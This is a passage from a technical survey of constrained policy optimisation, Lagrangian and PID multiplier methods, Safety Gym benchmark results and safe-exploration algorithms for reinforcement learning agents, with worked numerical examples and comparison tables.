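With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term, which is the permitted excess, is about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy's discounted total cost can exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. At γ = 0.995, the value in the original experiments, the permitted excess rises to about 563, while the maximum total is 200. Reducing the excess from 140 to 1 by changing only δ would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. The situation is somewhat better than these figures suggest because ε also shrinks as the two policies get closer, but ε is a maximum over all states and a batch covers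 only some of them.

Under the guarantee, excesses need not accumulate. Each update compares a new estimate of J_C(πₖ) with d, so the permitted excess is measured from the limit and not from the previous policy's cost. This holds only while some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate condition, and it does not cover a policy that needs the recovery step.

The proof also assumes exact expectations and an exact solution of the update. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in the practical algorithm: sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. The bound accounts for none of these errors. In the humanoid experiment, a batch held about 50 full-length episodes, so the estimate of J_C(πₖ) was uncertain. The guarantee also covers only the expected total cost, not the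 cost of individual episodes.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running along a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip that excludes most of the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" attempted both tasks, and a simple humanoid attempted only Circle. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather. Each experiment had 5 training runs for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

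The main comparison was with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which keeps its multiplier from one update to the next and adjusts it gradually:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(πₖ) − d)).

CPO and PDO used the same kind of trust region. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at it in the two with the point mass. PDO usually ended with a feasible policy but often overshot or overcorrected during training. In the ant's Circle task, PDO's cost was about right until roughly the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier λ. Starting λ at 1,000 for the point mass kept the cost down but could greatly reduce the reward.

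In all but one of these experiments, CPO limited a modified cost. To leave a safety margin, the algorithm added the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps to each step's cost. A separate small network learned to estimate this probability during training. This modification, called cost shaping, also provides a signal before the robot enters an unsafe state. In a comparison of the true cost with and without shaping, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, though CPO without it was still close to the limit.

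Achiam and colleagues also trained policies with TRPO and a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of cost. In the ant's Circle task, a penalty of 1 led to high rewards and massive costs, while with a penalty of 5 the ant avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. The can-collecting robot showed a similar jump between penalties of 9 and 11. Any useful penalty for the ant must lie between 1 and 5, and a designer would have to find it by training repeatedly. CPO needed only the cost limit d, but the researchers had to change a setting for the ant and the humanoid, because the usual way of estimating advantages greatly exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps.

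CPO's earlier results did not fully carry over to the harder tasks in Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues found it worse at keeping to its cost limits than algorithms that gradually adjust a Lagrange multiplier.

### Projecting back onto the limit

CPO's recovery step ignores reward until the policy is close enough to the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) replaces this step with a two-part update that works the same way for feasible and infeasible policies. The algorithm, PCPO, takes the TRPO step as if there were no limit, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is at most d.

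In the two-weight example, PCPO always begins with the step (0.1, 0.1). From a cost of 24, the projection shortens this to (0.05, 0.1), for a predicted gain of 1.5, compared with 1.82 for CPO. From a cost of 29, the projection gives (−0.2, 0.1), which lowers the predicted cost to 25 in one step, while CPO's recovery step lowers it only to 26.2. However, PCPO's step has length 0.22, which exceeds the trust-region radius of 0.14, and predictions are less reliable further from the current policy. The worst-case bound is the same as CPO's for a feasible policy, but if the policy exceeds the limit by v, the longer step increases δ in the bound to δ + v²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b). With v = 4 in the example, δ triples and the permitted excess grows by a factor of √3 if ε stays the same.

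Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks, with five runs each. They report that PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier algorithms. For the point mass in Circle, PCPO had 66 times less violation than CPO at the same reward.

Later tests suggest that much of this safety comes from caution. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) compared ten algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. On two of the tasks, PCPO's violations during training were much smaller than CPO's, but its rewards were also lower. PCPO earned 1,710 to CPO's 3,107 on a task where an ant has to run without going too fast, and 1,228 to 2,824 with a two-legged "half-cheetah".

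### A trust region that ends at the limit

The cost condition in CPO has no effect on a step until the step reaches the limit. Updates can therefore move a policy straight towards the limit and overshoot it when the estimates are slightly wrong. To address this, Milosevic and colleagues' algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a term to the divergence, which measures the distance between policies. The term rises ever more steeply as a policy's cost approaches the limit d and is infinite for any policy whose cost exceeds it. The trust region then contains only feasible policies, however large δ is.

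In the quadratic approximation, this replaces H with

H + β bbᵀ / (d − J_C(πₖ)),

where β sets the strength of the effect. As the margin d − J_C(πₖ) shrinks, movement in the direction that raises the cost uses up more of the trust region. With β = 0.01 in the two-weight example, a policy with a cost of 24 takes the step (0.026, 0.129), which raises the predicted cost to 24.5, half as far as CPO would go. At a cost of 15 the step is (0.077, 0.108), much closer to TRPO's (0.1, 0.1).

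This change leaves the objective alone so, unlike a penalty, it does not alter which policy is best. Milosevic and colleagues prove that training that starts from a feasible policy stays feasible and reaches the best feasible reward, provided that the steps are infinitely small, the gradients are exact and the class of policies is rich enough. The practical algorithm, C-TRPO, loses this guarantee. The new distance depends on the cost of a policy that has not yet acted, so C-TRPO has to estimate the surrogate cost from samples and use that instead. When a policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm minimises cost until the cost falls to 80 per cent of d, which keeps the policy from hovering around the limit.

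The table compares CPO and C-TRPO on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, after 10 million steps and five runs each. Cost regret is the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeded the limit, summed over all updates.

| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,107 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,824 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 105 |
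| Hopper, speed limit | 1,696 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,570 | 5,513 | 117 | 186 |
| Racing car, circle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point mass, reach a goal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Point mass, push a box | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| Car, press buttons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO cut cost regret by 70 to 91 per cent on three of the speed-limit tasks with almost no loss of reward. The reduction was smaller for the racing car and almost nothing in the last three rows, where the policies also ended with costs above 25 (29.6, 27.1 and 36.8). The 80 per cent rule alone does not explain the improvement, since CPO with that rule still had more regret on average across the tasks than C-TRPO without it. C-TRPO was not always the safest algorithm. P3O, which applies a fixed penalty to costs above the limit, had a regret of only 11 on the ant task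 and a slightly higher reward than C-TRPO (3,122), but on the goal task its reward was 5.7, about a quarter of C-TRPO's.

### Updates that need only gradients

CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO all have to work with the matrix H. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by solving the update without the network. If a policy could assign any probabilities it liked, the best one in the trust region would be

π*(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp((A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ),

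where τ is the multiplier of the trust region. Suppose two actions are equally likely at present, and one has a reward advantage and a cost advantage of 1 while the other has −1 for both. With τ = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, the probability of the costly action rises to 66 per cent. With λ = 2, it falls to 21 per cent. The algorithm, FOCOPS, then trains the network towards π* with ordinary gradient steps.

Calculating the exact λ and τ for every update would take too much computation, so FOCOPS fixes τ and adjusts λ gradually with the same kind of rule as PDO. The practical algorithm uses d only in that rule. CPO recalculates the weight on cost at every update, whereas the weight in FOCOPS depends on how far earlier policies were from the limit.

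FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on each of six speed-limit tasks and two Circle tasks, with ten runs per task. On the Circle task with the ant, FOCOPS earned 966 and CPO earned 391, both with a mean cost of about 50, the limit. FOCOPS slightly exceeded the cost limit on two of the speed-limit tasks, while CPO stayed within it on all six.

FOCOPS assumes a feasible starting policy. Zhang and colleagues report that it recovered from an infeasible one on two tasks because λ kept rising, but the derivation does not cover this case. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, design an update that has a solution from any starting policy. Their algorithm, FCPO, replaces the cost condition with a penalty on the excess alone:

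σ · max(0, predicted cost − d).

The two problems have the same best policy if σ is at least as large as the multiplier. For the delivery vehicle with a limit of 7, each unit of cost above the limit adds 0.4 to the reward, so any σ above 0.4 makes exceeding the limit worse than staying at it. There is no penalty below the limit, so the penalty does not push the vehicle's cost below 7. This creates a kink in the function at the limit, d. A fixed penalty on all cost has no such kink, which is why no value of it could single out the right policy for the can-collecting robot. Because the kink also makes the function awkward to optimise, FCPO alternates between improving the policy, updating an auxiliary variable for the excess and updating a multiplier.

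Sun and colleagues compared the algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO's mean cost was under the limit on six tasks and CPO's on four. On a swimming task, FCPO's reward was 147 and CPO's was 39. CPO also took 22 to 32 per cent more computing time. Both exceeded the limit on the two tasks where a robot must reach a goal among obstacles, FCPO with costs of 29.8 and 31.4 and CPO with 26.5 and 30.3. FOCOPS had costs of 84 and 92 on the two Circle tasks, in sharp contrast to its earlier results on Circle.

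These numbers come from policies trained with one random seed and tested with ten, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs. One task has identical figures for CPO and P3O, which suggests a copying error. The tests also made the policies deterministic, which changes what is measured. In Circle, the point mass had a reward of about 47 during training and 96 in the test. An optimal policy for a CMDP may need to randomise, so the cost of its deterministic version can be above or below the limit.

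Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from the weakness of gradual multipliers that the ant's Circle task exposed, the delay between a violation and the response. Their algorithm keeps a gradual λ but adds an immediate correction when the predicted cost exceeds d. The effective price of cost becomes approximately

λ + α · (predicted cost − d) / ‖b‖²,

where α sets the strength of the correction and ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient. A predicted excess of 4 adds 0.01α when ‖b‖ is 20, and α when it is 2. Where the cost changes steeply a small push is enough and a large one would overshoot, while a flat region needs a stronger push. The correction is zero whenever the predicted cost is within the limit, so the gradual multiplier alone sets the price there.

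## Lagrangian methods and the Safety Gym results

Lagrangian methods, including the PDO algorithm that Achiam and colleagues compared with CPO, gradually adjust the multiplier λ according to the agent's measured cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the test suite of that name, explains the idea with a self-driving car that pays a fine for every collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

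### The primal-dual loop

Each round of training has three steps. The agent acts for a batch of episodes, which gives an estimate of its cost J_C. The program then changes the multiplier by the same rule as PDO,

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

so λ rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. In the code that accompanies SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, this last step uses the advantage (A − λA_C)/(1 + λ). The division stops a large λ from causing very large updates. Researchers call the loop primal-dual because it alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual one). The limit d appears only in the second step.

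Almost any algorithm can perform the third step. TRPO-Lagrangian uses TRPO, and PPO-Lagrangian uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler algorithm that discourages large policy changes by clipping the objective.

A small model shows why the loop tends to overshoot. Suppose the limit is 25, pursuing reward adds 10 to the cost at every update, and each unit of λ subtracts 10, so the cost is steady when λ is 1. Let α be 0.02, and suppose the cost has just risen from 15 to 25 with λ still at 0. The last two columns show a modified rule, explained below.

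| Update | Cost, plain rule | λ, plain rule | Cost, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.56 | 39 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 1.45 | 35.6 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 34.7 | 2.00 | 28.0 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 14.7 | 1.79 | 23.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 22.8 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 0.18 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 24.9 | 0.97 |

Under the plain rule, λ is only 0.56 when the cost reaches 43, so the cost keeps rising. λ passes 1 at the third update but keeps growing while the cost is above the limit of 25. At its peak of 2, λ pushes the cost down to 2.5, far below the limit, and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. λ then falls too far and the cycle repeats. The cost exceeds the limit at six of the 14 updates in a cycle, although its average over the cycle is just under 25.

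A larger α shortens the delay. With α = 0.08, the peak cost in the model falls from 47 to 37 and the cycle takes half as long. But real cost estimates are noisy, and a large α makes λ follow the noise. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation for another library, OmniSafe, warns that a large starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to constraint violations.

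### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the loop as a problem in control engineering. The plain rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as it does in the model. They add two terms that are standard in industrial controllers:

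λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running sum of Δ (never allowed below 0), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or 0 if the cost fell. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the plain rule with α = K_I.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to an excess at once and returns to zero when the excess ends. With K_P = 0.04 in the model, λ reaches 1.04 by the second update, and the cost peaks at 39 and settles near 25. The derivative term, K_D ∂, responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit. With K_D = 0.04 added, λ is already 0.4 when the cost reaches 25, and the peak falls to 36. The integral term is still necessary because, with the proportional term alone, λ could stay at 1 only if the cost stayed 25 above the limit.

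Stooke and colleagues support this with an equation for the simpler problem of minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x would be the network's weights and g the excess cost. In continuous time, the plain loop follows

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0,

the equation of a spring with damping A. A proportional term of strength β changes the damping to A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can slow the oscillation but never feed it.

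The experiments used PPO on Safety Gym tasks. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, costs under the plain rule oscillated throughout training, and a proportional term damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. On a harder task, where the same robot must reach a series of goals, the proportional term kept the cost steady over a wide range of K_I while returns stayed high. The plain rule could also remove the oscillations on the button task, but only with K_I as high as 0.1, at which point λ swung between extremes and the final return was lower.

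The right λ also depends on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but requires a λ ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this correction, training runs with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 were nearly identical.

Later tests of the PID method gave mixed results. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules using four learning algorithms on each of two tasks. PID control reduced the share of training spent in violation in seven of the eight cases, but usually by a modest amount, such as from 68 to 62 per cent with PPO on a task where a car pushes a box. The paper's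 own rule gradually lowers the target from the current cost to d and estimates the disturbance that policy changes cause. It gave the lowest share of training in violation in all eight cases, though that share still ranged from 29 to 71 per cent.

### The Safety Gym environments

Stooke and colleagues could compare their rule with published results because Safety Gym had appeared the year before. Ray and colleagues built it because papers on safe exploration used different tasks and measures. Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Each robot has three tasks. In Goal it moves to a series of positions, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a target.

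Among the obstacles, hazards are areas that the robot can drive through, but at a cost, vases are light objects that move when touched, and pillars are fixed. Gremlins move about, so the robot has to avoid them. Pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The robot senses all of these through simulated lidar. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

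Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no constraints, level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many. Levels 1 and 2 together make 18 constrained environments.

Ray and colleagues measure the average return, the average cost per episode and the cost rate over all of training. They count all costs in the cost rate, not only those above the limit d, because each unsafe event carries about the same risk whether or not the total exceeds d. They rank any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, regardless of return.

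### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments with a cost limit of 25 and three runs each. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. In the table, a value of 1 equals the result of PPO without constraints. Violation is the average excess over the limit, so 0 means the final policies met the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
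|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only 41 per cent of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed about 98 per cent. This reversed the ranking from 2017, when CPO had kept closer to its limits than PDO. OpenAI described the result as "overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a joint first author of the Safety Gym paper, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the reversal.

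Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned failure predictor that corrected almost all of this error in the 2017 study, so the two studies tested slightly different methods. They tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results may not show any algorithm at its best.

The control view suggests why Lagrangian methods tolerate the same kind of error. If CPO's estimates repeatedly understate the next policy's cost by 3, each update targets a cost of 25 but produces a policy with a cost of 28. A Lagrangian method with the same bias would measure 28 and keep raising λ until the measured cost fell to 25.

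Unconstrained PPO earns its reward partly by driving through danger areas, so no safe policy may be able to reach a normalised return of 1, and nobody knows the best feasible return in these environments. The constraint therefore accounts for some of the lost return, but Doggo's results suggest that the algorithms also failed to learn. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0 on the six Doggo environments and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, compared with 0.348 and 0.565 on the six for Point. Doggo learned to walk with ordinary PPO but hardly learned the tasks with the Lagrangian versions, and a robot that goes nowhere can easily meet a collision limit. CPO did earn reward with Doggo (0.552), but its violation there was 1.065, worse than with no constraint.

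*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with other robots, found much the same. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, while methods like CPO sacrificed safety to keep their reward on complex robots. With robot arms, however, the Lagrangian methods had difficulty earning reward.

### How the methods compare now

Most researchers now use Safety-Gymnasium, which adds running robots with speed limits. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after 10 million training steps, all with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the number of tasks on which each algorithm's mean cost was within the limit, and its average results over the eight navigation tasks, which use the Point and Car robots.

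| Algorithm | Speed tasks within limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within limit (of 8) | Mean navigation cost | Mean navigation return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0 | 0 | 184 | 25.8 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40.1 | 7.8 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 33.7 | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 32.6 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| PPO with PID | 6 | 2 | 30.2 | 2.2 |
| TRPO with PID | 6 | 4 | 24.0 | 6.5 |

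On the speed tasks, CPO is as reliable as any of the others. On the navigation tasks, it still has the highest cost of the constrained methods, but the gap is much smaller than in 2019. With the same normalisation as the 2019 results, CPO's violation on these eight tasks averages about 0.16, and TRPO-Lagrangian's about 0.03. CPO's 2019 average for Point and Car was about 0.36, but that set also included Push. Low returns remain the larger problem. On a task where the car presses buttons, unconstrained PPO earns 17.5, while none of the six constrained algorithms in the table earns more than 1.

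Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran a much larger comparison on a simulator that uses graphics processors and trains up to 200 times as fast. They tested seven constrained methods, not including CPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit of 25 in 23 of the 24 settings but had the highest safe return in only two. P3O had the highest safe return in eight settings and met the limit in 71 per cent of all 24. FOCOPS had the highest in six and met the limit in 83 per cent. PPO with PID control met it in 79 per cent, so here the extra terms gave a little more reward but less safety.

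Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much such rankings depend on chance and tuning. With three runs per task, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the mean final score, and with five runs about 22 per cent. In the 2019 results across 18 environments, CPO's violation was more than 20 times that of the Lagrangian methods, which is too large a gap for this noise to explain. Many differences in newer tables are small enough to be noise. Settings unrelated to safety can affect rankings just as much. On one pushing task, changing PPO's clipping setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them ahead of FOCOPS.

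### One limit or several

Ray and colleagues chose the limit of 25 for their experiments, and it has become a convention. OmniSafe uses it for every task, and so does *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Practice is beginning to vary. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 for all the methods it compares, and *SGPC* (2026) adds tests at 15 and 5. Tomilin and colleagues use 25 for their main results and vary the limit in an appendix.

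Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that which method works better can depend on the cost limit. They compared the plain rule with PID control at two limits on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten runs per setting. On the ant speed task, only PID control met a limit of 25, but both met a limit of 400, where the plain rule earned more reward (2,727 to 2,204). On the Point pushing task, only the plain rule met a limit of 10, and only PID control met a limit of 25.

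The PID rule in this comparison was a weak version of the method, because it had no derivative term and K_P equalled K_I, so the proportional term added only as much as one more update of the integral. In Stooke and colleagues' runs on the button task with Doggo, K_P was 100 times K_I. The comparison shows that rankings change with the limit, but it is poor evidence against PID control in general.

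Spoor and colleagues also trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost, which gives an empirical version of the graph of V(d). For the Point robot on the Circle task, the graph is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat, so a limit of 25 reduces return only slightly. For the one-legged hopper, it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The exact graph for a CMDP never gets steeper as the limit rises, so the steep section above 300 probably reflects imperfect training or smoothing of the data. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every task at both a strict and a loose limit, such as 20 and 150 for Circle.

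They trained new policies for each new limit in their study. Stooke and colleagues instead changed the limit during a run, raising it after 5 million steps from 10 to 35 on a Point task and from 50 to 100 on a Car task. The derivative term slowed the rise in cost that followed and reduced the overshoot. The new limit d affects the multiplier λ at the next update, but the policy changes only because training continues. Ray and colleagues proposed testing how quickly an agent trained on level 1 of a task adapts to level 2, where the hazards are different.

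## Keeping costs low while the agent is still learning

A Lagrangian method raises its multiplier only after the agent has incurred too much cost, which is too late for an agent that must stay within its limit from the first episode. Such an agent must estimate the cost of actions it has never tried, even though it can measure that cost directly only by trying them.

Nobody can guarantee that an agent will explore safely unless the designer knows something about the task before learning starts. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action leads to permanent reward and another to permanent harm, and the agent can only guess which is which because nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

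### What the designer has to know

The most common assumption is that the agent starts with a safe baseline policy, which may perform the task badly but meets the cost limit. The agent can follow this policy to collect its first data without a violation, but the data cover only the states that the baseline visits. To learn about anything else, the agent has to deviate from the baseline, which requires slack, a gap between the baseline's expected cost and the limit.

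Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 15, the limit is 25, and an episode of 1,000 steps can cost at most 1,000. If the agent runs an untested policy in a randomly chosen share p of its episodes, the expected cost is at most 15(1 − p) + 1,000p. This stays within 25 as long as p is no more than about 1 per cent. With a baseline cost of 24, the share drops to 0.1 per cent, and with a baseline cost of 25 the agent can't run any untested policies. The calculation requires a bound on the cost per step and a known gap between the baseline's expected cost and the limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* finds essentially the same two assumptions behind most zero-violation results for agents with a safe fallback. Even if the expected cost stays within the limit, a single untested episode could cost 1,000, because the limit applies only to the average.

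Another useful assumption is that costs are smooth, meaning that neighbouring states have similar costs. A measurement in one state then limits what the cost can be in the next, even if the agent has never been there. This is reasonable for the slope of a hillside, but Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* that it fails in driving, where a small difference in steering can separate a safe pass from a collision. Finally, if the transition model is known, the agent can predict before it acts where an action leads and whether there is a way back.

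### Growing a set of safe states

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combine smoothness with a known, deterministic transition model. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, requires a safety value g(s) to stay at or above a threshold h at every step. The agent starts in a few states that the designer knows to be safe, and it does not know g or the rewards anywhere else. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from nearby measurements, gives upper and lower confidence bounds on g for each state.

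One of their test problems is a Mars rover for which slopes above 25 degrees are unsafe. Suppose measurements put the slope of one square between 8 and 12 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees from each square to the next. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It certifies squares by their worst case. Two squares away the slope is at most 12 + 10 = 22 degrees, so that square passes. Three squares away it could be 27 degrees, so that square does not.
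2. It removes any square that the rover cannot reach safely, or from which it could not return through safe squares. The flat floor of a steep crater fails this test.
3. It looks for "expanders", which are certified squares where a better measurement might enlarge the set. The measured square is one: if its slope turned out to be 8 degrees, the slope three squares away would be at most 23 degrees.
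4. The rover drives to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, staying inside the certified set, and takes measurements on the way.

Once the set has stopped growing, the agent optimises reward inside it. It assumes the highest plausible reward wherever it is unsure, which encourages it to visit those places.

Certifying everything wastes time on ground that the rover has no reason to visit. Wachi and Sui therefore add a stopping test, ES². It computes the best route assuming the lowest plausible reward for certified squares and the highest for possibly safe squares outside the certified set. If even this route stays inside the set, exploration can end. On a 40-by-30 grid based on real Mars elevation data, plain SNO-MDP earned 49 per cent of the reward available to a rover with full knowledge, and SNO-MDP with ES² earned 78 per cent. A variant that weighs each outside square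 by its probability of being safe earned 81 per cent, but there is no proof that its reward is near-optimal.

No method in the comparison, including two older ones, took an unsafe action. The proof guarantees this with high probability if the designer's bounds on smoothness are correct and the confidence bounds are wide enough. In the experiments, Wachi and Sui used a fixed width instead of the formula in the proof, so the results support the practical algorithm more than they test the theorem.

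*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had already required that the agent have a way back. In its grid example, moving east is safe with probability 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. The exact safety constraint is NP-hard to compute with, so the method substitutes a stricter one. It finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP, then the best exploration policy by solving a CMDP. The CMDP's randomised policies sometimes wandered without exploring much, so the researchers removed the randomness in a way that favoured safety.

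### Turning a total into a condition on each state

A limit on the expected total does not tell the agent what it may do in any particular state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Here L(s) works as an allowance for all the cost still to come from state s. It is at most d at the start and 0 at the end of the episode. In every state, a policy must satisfy

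Σₐ π(a|s) [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s).

On average, the current cost plus the next state's allowance must be no more than the current state's allowance. If a policy meets this condition in every state, its expected total cost from the starting state is at most the value of L there, and so at most d. The condition is easy to impose because it is linear in the policy's probabilities.

The allowances are calculated from a feasible baseline policy. Suppose a ten-step task has a cost limit of 5 and the baseline's expected cost is 3. Spreading the slack of 2 over the ten steps adds 0.2 per step. In a state with four steps to go, where the baseline's expected remaining cost is 1, the allowance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The baseline's action and a shortcut both have no immediate cost, but the baseline's action leads to a state with an allowance of 1.6 and the shortcut leads to one with an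 allowance of 2.6. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p and the baseline's action otherwise, the expected next allowance is 1.6 + p. This can't exceed 1.8, so p can be at most 0.2.

Dividing the slack in advance can exclude the best policy, which might use both units on one valuable shortcut. Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to optimal. Their safe policy iteration improves the policy repeatedly, using each result as the next baseline. Changing the cost limit d changes the slack and therefore every allowance. A limit of 4 would reduce the extra per step to 0.1, and a limit below 3 would make the baseline itself infeasible.

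With an exact model, every policy in this sequence is feasible. For larger problems, Chow and colleagues developed versions that estimate the allowances with function approximation. If the estimate of L is too high, the agent may exceed the limit while still satisfying the condition it checks.

### Measuring a whole learning run

Researchers judge a run of K episodes by two sums. Regret is the reward that the agent loses by not following the best feasible policy π* from the start, and violation is the total excess cost:

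Regret = Σₖ (J(π*) − J(πₖ)) and Violation = Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d).

Many older results use a weaker measure of violation, which adds up J_C(πₖ) − d without the maximum, so an episode below the limit cancels one above it. In the previous section's small model of the plain Lagrangian rule, six updates in each cycle exceed the limit by a total of 100, and the others fall below it by slightly more than that in total. The weaker measure therefore gives a violation of zero after any number of cycles. Without cancellation, the violation is 100 per cycle, or 10,000 after 100 cycles.

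In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) give automated anaesthesia as a case where it makes no sense to let results in some episodes offset those in others, since a few severe errors can do irreversible harm. They call the measures that don't allow this offsetting strong regret and strong violation. In strong regret, a high reward in an unsafe episode cannot make up for a low reward in a safe one.

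The phrase "zero violation" sometimes refers only to the policy that comes out of training, as in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021). The paper's algorithm solves a slightly stricter problem, so that the remaining error does not push the final policy over the real limit. It needs a simulator that can return a sample for any chosen state and action. The number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best reward is proportional to 1/ε², where the best earlier result was 1/ε⁵. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many samples instead of 100,000 times. The result does not cover harm to a robot that has to learn in the real world.

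### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an agent can still plan with confidence bounds, provided that it treats reward and cost differently. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, do this for problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of H steps. The agent knows a baseline policy and its expected cost. It runs only the baseline for the first K₀ episodes. Before each later episode it makes three adjustments to what it has measured:

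- It adds a margin to the estimated cost of each action, which is larger for actions that it has seldom tried.
- It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of the same actions.
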